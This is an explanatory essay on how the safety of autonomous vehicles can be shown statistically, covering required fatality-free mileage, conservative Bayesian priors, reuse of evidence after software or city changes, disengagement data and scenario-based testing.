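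The other shortcut is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a vote among the versions. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot confirm independence at the level that matters. Even if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, several times more often than predicted, testers would have to run the system for over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. The argument in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that relies on two independent sensing subsystems has the same problem.

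Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published on the problem in 1993. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues summarise the general conclusion that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could, on its own, give enough confidence that they are. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

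Whether driving requires "ultrareliability" depends on the safety target. Butler and Finelli set the threshold at 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate of 2013 is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so matching human drivers is a slightly less demanding target. A large fleet can drive the distance needed to demonstrate it, which no flight-control test could cover. The European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is at the threshold. By the rule of three, demonstrating it requires 30 million hours without a death, or a little over eight years for 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day. A developer would need 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that its system is 100 times safer than human drivers.

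### How the assumptions can mislead

Engineers use the same mathematics for ordinary driver assistance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking, which can brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers start with the average distance between human rear-end collisions, apply a safety factor to set a stricter target, and use a Poisson model to calculate how far the system must drive. The model assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but neither assumption is exactly true on the road.

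Failure rates differ between day and night or sun and snow, but this doesn't bias the bound as long as the test follows the operational profile. Suppose the death rate at night is five times the daytime rate, and night driving makes up 5% of the test but 20% of the service. The death rate in service is then 50% higher than in the test, and the bound is too optimistic. Testing mainly in difficult places makes it too pessimistic.

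The outcomes of different miles also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads a vehicle to make a series of mistakes. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one snowstorm could affect hundreds of them. If deaths came in groups of three, a system with the human death rate would have a fatal event only a third as often, and it would take 824 million miles without a death to support the claim that takes 275 million when deaths are independent. Assuming independence would then understate the miles needed. Salako and Zhao find that the assumption is sometimes harmless, but they also find cases where a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This is presumably because a few isolated failures are evidence against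 clustering, while an unbroken run of successes doesn't show whether failures would cluster.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but developers update it during testing. Counting miles driven by earlier versions understates the safety of an improved version and overstates the safety of one with a new fault. Restarting the count after each update avoids overstating safety, but a developer who updates every few months would never reach 275 million miles.

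Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known, and acknowledged that this made their figures too low. Random variation in a national count of nearly 40,000 deaths is small, but the rate changes over time. It rose from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025, so a system that beat the benchmark in 2021 might not beat today's. The rate varies even more between states. In 2025 it was 0.47 in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico, so a system would need 637 million miles without a death to meet the Rhode Island benchmark and 188 million to meet New Mexico's. The national rate is too easy a benchmark for a fleet that drives in a safe state.

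The required mileage also depends on what is counted. Leaving out deaths in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles and raises the requirement from 252 to 361 million miles. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths lowers the requirement to 177 million miles. The National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces NHTSA's count of 55,620 such vehicles in 2024, or 1.69 per 100 million miles. This is the right comparison if the test counts every fatal crash that involves a robotaxi, whoever caused it. Using deaths per mile in that test would hold the robotaxi to a stricter standard than human drivers.

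For crashes, the main uncertainty is still under-reporting: NSC estimates 13.1 million crashes in 2024, against NHTSA's 6.2 million from police reports.

### Before and after release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that driving the necessary distances to demonstrate performance before release was "an impossible proposition". They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of. Fleets have since grown much larger, and Waymo's passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Fleets can now cover the distances faster than the RAND report estimated, but its calculation of how many miles are needed still holds. American drivers together cover 275 million miles in about 44 minutes, so a technology in general use would soon reach that distance, while a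 prototype would take a very long time.

Miles driven after release cannot justify the release, and the public bears the risk while they accumulate. Over the 275 million miles, a system exactly at the human rate would have three deaths on average, and one twice as dangerous would have six. Estimating a death rate at the human level to within 20% means waiting for 96 deaths. Some other evidence therefore has to justify the release. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the road driving needed and found that none could fully replace it and every promising one had gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

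Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles in a year, a distance over which human driving would result in about 17 reported injuries. A pilot of that size could reveal that a system injures people several times as often as human drivers do. But even if nobody died during the pilot, the 95% upper bound on the system's death rate would be more than 12 times the human rate.

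## Can earlier evidence shorten the road test, and does it survive a change?

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers already know about a system before its first mile from analysing the design, testing the parts and running the software in simulation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recounts that the RAND report prompted other researchers to work out how to combine such evidence with a record of safe driving. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor expresses earlier knowledge as probabilities and updates them as results come in.

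### Updating a belief about the death rate

Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities, and gives each a probability of 50%. Either the system has the human death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or it has a hundredth of that rate. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. A system with the human rate had a 34% chance of producing this record, and the safer system had a 99% chance. Using Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the odds that the system is the safer one by the ratio of these two chances, about 2.9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.9 to 1, so the probability rises to about 75%.

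In a full analysis, the assessor begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a weight to every possible failure rate x. After k deaths in n miles, the assessor multiplies each weight by xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. A Bayesian confidence of 95% means that, given the prior and the record, there is a 95% probability that the rate is under the limit.

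The difficulty is choosing the prior. Statisticians have standard priors for people who don't want to commit to a particular belief about the rate. A uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 alike, while a Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 275 million miles without a death, the same as in the RAND report, to conclude with 95% confidence that a system is no deadlier than human drivers. Switching to a Jeffreys prior reduces this to 176 million miles, even though the assessor knows nothing more about the car.

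If there had been 43 deaths, the requirements from the two priors would differ by only about 1%, because that much data outweighs almost any reasonable prior. With few or no deaths, the prior largely determines the answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that assessors who add assumptions for mathematical convenience then risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

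### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids those added assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, starting from the idea that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

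In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues work this out for road tests. Their assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the death rate is no higher than ε, the engineering goal that the developers were trying to reach.
- The death rate is certainly no lower than a floor, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect.

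Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n miles without a death, that the death rate is at most p. We can find the least favourable prior by considering where each part of the probability could lie.

The share θ must lie somewhere between the floor and ε. Miles without a death favour low rates, so the least helpful place for this share is the top of its range, at ε. The rest, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favourable prior has nothing there. Far above p, a clean record would soon make the rate implausible. The most stubborn doubt is therefore about a rate only just above p. In the worst case, then, the whole distribution shrinks to two points, with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ at p. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence

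C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and, solving for the miles needed,

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

In the paper's example, p is the human death rate of 2013, ε is a hundredth of it, and the target confidence is 95%. With 90% prior confidence that the system has met its goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough. With 10%, it takes 476 million. Other starting points follow from the formula:

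| Prior confidence that the system is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical figure of 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test, because they have already assumed what the test is meant to show.

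No number of miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. If the claimed rate p is below the goal ε, the worst-case prior gives no probability to rates that satisfy the claim, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero. The prior is this severe because the assessor said the rate was probably no higher than ε but gave no reason to think it was lower. Claims only slightly weaker than the goal also require many miles. With 90% prior confidence, showing that the system is 90 times safer than human drivers takes about 62 billion miles, compared with 25 billion by the classical method. An assessor who has separate evidence for a lower rate can add it as another belief.

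Under the same 90% belief, a system with one death needs about 1.56 billion miles to support the claim that 69 million would have supported without it. A uniform prior would require 435 million. The requirement rises so much because the least favourable prior depends on the record. After a death, that prior places the share θ at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the system having met its goal. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement to 920 million miles. Few people could say which floor is right, so the figures for records with deaths are much less firm than those for clean records.

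An assessor also has to work out the worst-case prior separately for each question. The prior that gives the highest average death rate puts its doubtful share at a different point from the prior that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other always makes the system look better than the evidence justifies.

### What could justify 90%?

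Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on a separate safety subsystem that performs a simple task, such as stopping the car, without machine learning. Hasuo's small decision module with a simple braking controller is an example. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, then ask what fraction of similar systems verified the same way turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures can add confidence, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

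Assessors also need a procedure for turning this evidence into a number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points to structured methods for questioning experts, which American nuclear risk assessors have used where they lacked data. These methods make an expert's judgement easier to inspect and reduce some biases, but the judgement can still be wrong.

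A prior confidence of 90% in a hundredfold improvement would be hard to defend for a robotaxi. The natural evidence would be a record of how many earlier systems with that goal reached it. No such record can exist yet, because confirming the goal for even one system by driving alone would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. The argument therefore has to rest on engineering, and even a verified braking controller depends on perception. Zhao and colleagues present 90% as an illustration and acknowledge that how to support such strong beliefs still "requires investigation".

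In a set of workshop slides, Strigini (2025), one of the developers of CBI, uses simple arithmetic to show how much the remaining doubt matters. Say that an analyst is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, and that otherwise it could fail once in a hundred. The average probability of failure is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is 10,000 times the rate the analyst believes in. Becoming 95% sure would only halve this average. Strigini suggests looking for a "backup claim" instead. If other facts show that the system fails at most once in 10,000 missions even when the main analysis is wrong, the average falls to about 10⁻⁵. Evidence about how bad a system could be if it missed its goal may therefore be worth more than further evidence that it met the goal.

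### A new version or a new city

The calculations so far assume a constant death rate, but developers keep updating the software and expanding into new cities. IEC 61508, the standard on electronic control systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, although it is hard to say how relevant.

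The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues treats the two death rates as separate unknowns. The assessor keeps the belief that the old version met its goal with probability θ, and adds the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ. The same calculation applies to one version in two cities. The least favourable prior now has three points. For θ = 90% and φ = 80%, they are:

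| Probability | Death rate of the old version | Death rate of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | at the goal | at the goal |
| 10% | at the human limit | at the human limit |
| 20% | almost zero | at the human limit |

Only the top row supports the claim that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, so confidence in it starts at 70%. In general this starting value is θ + φ − 1. After m clean miles on the old version and n on the new one, the confidence is a / (a + b + c), where

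a = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ

b = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ

c = (1 − φ)(1 − f)ᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ

and f is the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80%, Zhao and colleagues give a figure of around 170 million, and their formula works out at 177 million.

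The old version needed 69 million miles with no earlier evidence. The new version needs more than twice as many, even though it starts with the old version's record and is probably no worse. This looks like a paradox. Why not discard the old record and start again?

Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They also point out that the two assessments begin from different beliefs. For the old version, the assessor had 90% confidence in the engineering goal itself, but for the new one, the assessor has only an indirect link to that goal, through a comparison that may be wrong. The formula supports their reply, since the old version's record reduces the miles the new version needs from 194 million to 177 million at φ = 80%, and from 79 million to 19 million at φ = 99%.

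The saving at 80% is small because the old version's record doesn't reduce the main doubt, which is that the old version is almost perfect and the new one isn't (the bottom row of the table). In that case we would expect the old version to have a clean record, so more clean miles from it don't make the case less likely. Even the most helpful old record, about 360 million clean miles, leaves 161 million miles for the new version to drive.

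Beyond that point, more fatality-free miles on the old version increase the amount of testing the new version needs. At φ = 99%, the new version needs no testing once the old one has driven about 93 million miles without a death, but it needs testing again once that figure reaches 14 billion. A system exactly at the engineering goal would have had one or two deaths by then, so having none suggests that the old version is even better than the goal. Under the worst-case prior, that is the case in which the new version is worse than the old one.

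An assessor with good reasons to be 90% confident in the new version's own design can include that confidence in the calculation. Salako and colleagues found that, even then, the new version could need more miles than if the assessor had ignored the old version. Part of the assessor's confidence might rest on the possibility that the new version is excellent but the old one crashes at once. The old version's first mile without a crash rules out that possibility, which removes that part of the confidence. Since slightly different statements of belief lead to very different mileages, a developer may be tempted to pick the statement that requires the fewest miles, which Salako and colleagues call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

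### Improvements that hold whatever the old rate was

These odd results arise because the belief that the new version is "probably no worse" allows the doubt to concentrate on the cases where the old version is very good. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) replace it with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement, that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate is.

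Under this belief, more success on the old version no longer reduces confidence in the new one. As the old record grows without limit, the confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the formula for a single system with φ in place of θ. If the old version has a long record, the assessor can therefore rely on confidence in the change instead of confidence in the design, and confidence in the change is often higher. In the robotaxi example, a φ of 92% would reduce the miles required for the new version from 69 million to about 47 million. With a φ of 95% or more, a long enough record for the old version could in theory make new road tests unnecessary.

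Whether the stronger belief is justified depends on how the new version was made. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car in dangerous situations, the new version should fail only where the old one also failed, however good or bad the old one was. Fixing a known fault is similar, except that repairs sometimes introduce new faults. If engineers instead build a replacement from scratch with better methods, they can say only that systems built this way tend to be better, and this one may be an exception.

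Earlier evidence is hard to apply to a retrained neural network because retraining can change the output for any image, including images that the old network handled correctly. Nobody can therefore show that the new failures are a subset of the old ones. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which may not make it safer.

### Other seasons and other cities

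Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, keep the software fixed and change the conditions. Their example is a car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as rain in the dark, make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios in either season, and ask how confident one can be that it fails less than once in 1,000.

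In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one, even though the change appears to be for the better. Further winter driving adds less and less. The ratio depends on the assumed 90%. A lower share of difficult situations supports that assumption but doesn't prove it, because summer could bring something the list of such situations leaves out, such as more children playing near the road. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

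Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise find that the record from before a change helps most while there is still little experience after it. This is useful to developers, who need to make decisions soon after an update.

Insurers have the same problem when they price coverage for a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses their traditional solution, a weighted average. In its simplest form, the estimated crash rate for a city is Z times the city's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the average over all cities. The weight Z is larger when there is more experience in the city and when cities differ more. For 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so each city's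 estimate depended more on the shared experience than on its own.

The same analysis treats every software release as a sudden change in risk, and allows for a version doing well in one city and badly in another. It is designed to give the most accurate estimate, not a cautious one like CBI's. That suits an insurer, who can correct a price the next year, but is less suitable for deciding whether a car may drive without a human. The analysis also covers crashes of all kinds, not deaths specifically.

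### Why fewer takeovers do not show a safer car

During tests with a safety driver, disengagements are much more common than crashes, and their rate has tended to fall as developers improve their systems. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models describe how failures become rarer over time and extrapolate the trend. Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with what happened next and used the errors to correct later ones. They recommend the corrected forecasts for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

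A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations that end well by luck. If a car makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes per million miles, the driver might at first notice 900 and take over each time. As the driver comes to trust the car and becomes less attentive, that number might fall to 450. The disengagement rate would halve, but the car would be just as dangerous as before. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

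The other reason is that a falling trend does not mean every update is an improvement. A forecast for the latest version, which is the one the developer wants to release, relies on data from earlier versions. If the latest update has introduced a serious fault, the forecast will not reflect it until failures occur.

Disengagement data could still contribute to a prior. Zhao and colleagues say engineers would first have to remove needless takeovers from the logs and add dangerous moments that nobody noticed. The engineers would also have to show that forecasts made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked for these models.

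### When the log does not show what kind of failure occurred

Even a cautious method can give an overconfident answer if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). A coarse log gives the number of failures but not their type.

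Their assessor has 90% prior confidence that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker limit. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. Suppose the first mistake comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor with a coarse log would ask for roughly ten billion more correct decisions before returning to 95% confidence, while one whose log gives the type of failure would ask for about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

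The gap arises because nearly all of a good monitor's mistakes may be false alarms, with a missed danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. One recorded miss is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses, a single miss reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor with the coarse log does not consider this, because the recorded mistake could have been a miss or a false alarm.

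Both assessors believe they are being cautious because they use the least favourable prior, but that prior guarantees a cautious result only for the evidence they put into the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the log and reporting the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

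The factor of a thousand is specific to this example and depends on the assumption that each type of error occurs at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions. The study also does not convert errors per decision into crashes per mile. For a safety assessment, the exact factor matters less than the fact that the coarse log made the requirement too low.

Better logs are sometimes hard to produce. Engineers can label the monitor's decision to allow a manoeuvre by watching what happens next, but if the monitor brakes, they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, as they do after a disengagement. They then label the stop as justified or a false alarm based partly on how they assume other road users would have reacted.

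## What do chosen scenarios show, and when have enough been tested?

A robotaxi may drive for weeks before a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses ahead of it in low sun. In scenario-based testing, testers decide which situations matter and stage them in simulation, on a track or on the road, instead of waiting for them to happen. According to Zhao and colleagues, the industry largely prefers this to driving the distances needed for statistical evidence, because so much driving is expensive and risky. Scenario tests can expose particular faults quickly, but it is much harder to say how safe a car is once it has passed them, or when its developers can stop testing.

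### From a description to a test run

Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. For the pedestrian at dusk, they might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A pedestrian crosses in front of the car at dusk |
| Abstract | The same description in a form that software can read | Entries for the road, the car, the pedestrian and the light, from a fixed vocabulary |
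| Logical | A range for each parameter | Car at 30–50 km/h, pedestrian at 0.5–2 m/s, sun 0–10° above the horizon |
| Concrete | An exact value for each parameter | Car at 42 km/h, pedestrian at 1.3 m/s, sun at 4° |

Testers can run only a concrete scenario. To turn it into a test case, they must add the items listed in the standard ISO 34505, including an objective, the steps to follow, the platform (such as a simulator or a track) and the expected result.

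A logical scenario contains endless concrete ones, so testers have to choose which ones to test. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) advise them to start from a hypothesis about what could be wrong, such as that failures are most likely at the extremes of a range. They argue that without such a hypothesis, nobody can show that sorting situations into types finds more faults than picking tests at random.

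A concrete scenario can also lose its value when the software changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a test that finds a fault when a car moves into a gap between two others on a motorway and cuts in too close to one of them. The next version of the software keeps larger distances and never changes lane in the same test, so it passes without showing how it changes lanes. Testers therefore have to generate new concrete scenarios for each version, and a growing library of old ones may test less than its size suggests.

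### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, uses the resulting four areas to explain its own risk assessment. For a robotaxi, they might contain the following:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses at noon and the car stops | A pedestrian crosses in low sun, and tests have shown that the car may not stop |
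| Unknown | A situation nobody has thought of, which the car would handle | A situation nobody has thought of, in which the car would hit someone |

Repairing the system and restricting its ODD shrink the known unsafe area. Exploratory tests and road driving turn unknown situations into known ones. Kodiak describes its assessment as ongoing, which makes sense because each new city or software version can add to any of the four areas.

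The division into four areas is useful for planning, but it does not measure risk. A logical scenario is rarely entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For example, the car may stop for pedestrians at every sun height except between 3° and 5°. The division also leaves out how often each situation occurs. A team that finds fifty previously unknown unsafe situations in a month may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

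### Why full coverage does not give the failure rate

The quantity θ from the earlier dusk example would measure the risk. It is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile, which Zhao and colleagues call the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs. If the logical scenarios cover the whole ODD without overlapping, θ is the sum of each one's failure probability, θᵢ, multiplied by its share of real driving, pᵢ.

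Coverage is the share of items on some list that have been tested, so it measures neither of these quantities. Suppose a team lists 1,000 logical scenarios, runs one concrete test in each, and sees no failures. Coverage is 100%, but a single pass is very weak evidence about θᵢ, because a system that failed in 95% of a logical scenario's concrete cases would still pass one random test 5% of the time.

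More tests help, but how the team distributes them also matters. Say there are 100 logical scenarios and the team runs 1,000 random tests in each, again without a failure. One scenario, following another car, makes up 30% of real driving. By the rule of three, its failure probability could still be 3/1,000, which alone would contribute 0.3 × 0.003, or 0.09%, to the pfs. If the team had divided the same 100,000 tests in proportion to real driving, the 95% bound on the pfs would be 3/100,000, or 0.003%. Testing every scenario equally makes the bound 30 times weaker, although both test programmes have full coverage.

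The percentage also depends on how finely testers divide the parameters. With three parameters and ten intervals for each, there are 1,000 cells, and 1,000 well-placed tests cover all of them. Halving the intervals creates 8,000 cells, so the same tests cover 12.5%, although the car is just as safe as before. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrariness as one reason to doubt coverage as a stopping rule.

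Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. A proposed framework for approving vehicles requires tests to cover the ODD adequately, so *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all its relevant aspects. A database with no cyclists in the rain fails such a check, whatever the pfs is.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing list of 95 kinds of conflict from a large American study of human driving, including 17 kinds of rear-end conflict and ten kinds of turning into another vehicle's path. People label some ten-second scenes from real drives, and a large AI model learns from them to label many more. A small model that needs little computing power then learns to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed.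 Developers can use the labels to see which conflicts their driving data lack. The labels record what the car encountered, not how well it responded. A list based on human driving may also omit conflicts specific to automated cars, such as those caused by braking hard for a shadow.

### Does hunting for faults beat ordinary driving?

Chosen scenarios might be the best way to reduce the failure rate, even if they don't measure it. Zhao and colleagues test this idea with a model that Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini published for ordinary software in 1998. In the simplest form of the model, the system has one fault. The fault's "failure region" is the set of concrete scenarios in which it causes a failure, and a randomly drawn scenario falls in this region with probability q. The model assumes that as soon as a test falls in this region, engineers repair the fault completely and introduce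 no new one.

In mile-based testing, the team meets t scenarios as they occur naturally. The chance that none of them lands in the failure region is (1 − q)ᵗ, in which case the pfs stays at q. Otherwise it falls to zero. The expected pfs after testing is therefore

q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, the team runs tᵢ tests in logical scenario i, and each has a probability dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected pfs is then

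q(1 − d₁)ᵗ¹(1 − d₂)ᵗ² … (1 − dₙ)ᵗⁿ

Zhao and colleagues compare the two for the same total number of tests. Their first example is a perception fault that can appear in any logical scenario and is equally easy to find in each, so every dᵢ has the same value d. Scenario-based testing is then better exactly when d is larger than q, that is, when the chosen tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

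Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 ordinary scenarios. If 10,000 test scenarios are drawn at random from ordinary driving, they have a 63% chance of triggering it. If the testers instead choose scenarios that are three times as likely to trigger it, the chance rises to 95%. If they misjudge what is difficult for the car and their scenarios trigger the fault only a fifth as often as ordinary driving, the chance falls to 18%. Such misjudgments can easily happen with learned perception, because people tend to choose situations that look difficult to people.

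In the second example, the fault affects only one of n logical scenarios, and the testers divide their scenario-based tests equally among all n. A test in the faulty scenario is equally likely to trigger the fault under either method, so the better method is the one that runs more tests there. The share of tests run in that scenario equals its frequency in real driving for mile-based testing, and 1/n for scenario-based testing. Scenario-based testing is therefore better when the faulty scenario's frequency is below 1/n, and mile-based testing is better when it is above 1/n.

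With 100 logical scenarios, 10,000 tests and a fault that causes a failure in 1% of cases within the faulty scenario, the chances of finding it are:

| Share of the faulty scenario in real driving | Ordinary driving | 100 tests in each logical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (pedestrians crossing in low sun) | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% (following another car) | over 99.9% | 63% |

Chosen scenarios leave fewer failures than ordinary driving in the top row and more in the bottom row, where the difference is much larger. In the top row, the fault causes ten failures per million scenarios. Ordinary driving leaves an expected nine of them, and chosen scenarios leave about four. In the bottom row, the fault causes 1,000 failures per million. Ordinary driving leaves almost none, and chosen scenarios leave an expected 366. A team that neglected common situations would leave far more failures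 in place than it removed by finding the rare fault. It makes sense to use ordinary driving to remove common faults and chosen scenarios to look for rare ones.

The model treats all failures alike and assumes that both kinds of test cost the same. In reality, a developer can run many simulated scenarios for the price of one drive, which favours testing chosen scenarios to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Real repairs may also be incomplete or cause new faults. The model is still enough to refute the idea that testing to find faults always improves safety more than the other method does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

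Rare faults are worth hunting if they can kill, though rare faults that only delay passengers may not be. Repairing the "5,000-year bugs" that E. Adams found in IBM's software achieves little, which seems to favour testing by ordinary driving over chosen scenarios. But in a vehicle driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, a fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years would cause one about every 1.1 billion miles. American drivers in 2013 averaged one death per 92 million miles, so twelve such faults would match the human death rate if each failure killed someone.

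### When hard tests do not cover easy ones

Many developers hope to run fewer tests by concentrating on the hardest situations, reasoning that a car that copes with those should cope with the rest. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tried to make this idea rigorous in their study of eight open autopilots.

They first calculated how hard a test can be while remaining fair. Suppose the car is about to merge onto a priority road, where another vehicle is approaching at the speed limit and a third is standing still just beyond the merge. The car needs three seconds to reach the merge, and the limit is 15 m/s, so the approaching vehicle must start at least 45 metres from the merge. If the car arrives at 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², it needs eight metres to stop, so the stationary vehicle must be at least that far beyond the merge. Gaps of 45 and eight metres make the hardest test in which the car can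 safely go first. With smaller gaps it has to wait, and a test that forced it to go would be unfair because it would be physically unable to do so safely.

Many test generators skip this calculation. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated crashes that one such tool, AV-Fuzzer, had produced. The other vehicles were to blame in 151 of them. A high count of "failures found" can therefore reflect the generator's choice of scenarios more than faults in the car.

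If the autopilot is rational in their sense, passing with gaps of 45 and eight metres means that it will also pass with any larger gaps, so testers don't need to test those. But five of the eight open autopilots sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier test after passing a harder one. The five were Apollo, which has separate modules for tasks such as planning, and all four "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Some autopilots also behaved differently when testers rotated the whole scene on the map without changing any distance or speed.

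Coverage has a similar problem. Completing a manoeuvre safely shows that a car would be safe from every point along the way only if its autopilot is determinate, meaning that it always acts the same way from the same state. The Carla simulator's autopilot crossed an intersection safely after starting 11 metres before the conflict point at 5 m/s. When the testers restarted it from a state it had passed through during that manoeuvre, it accelerated more gently and crashed. None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s.

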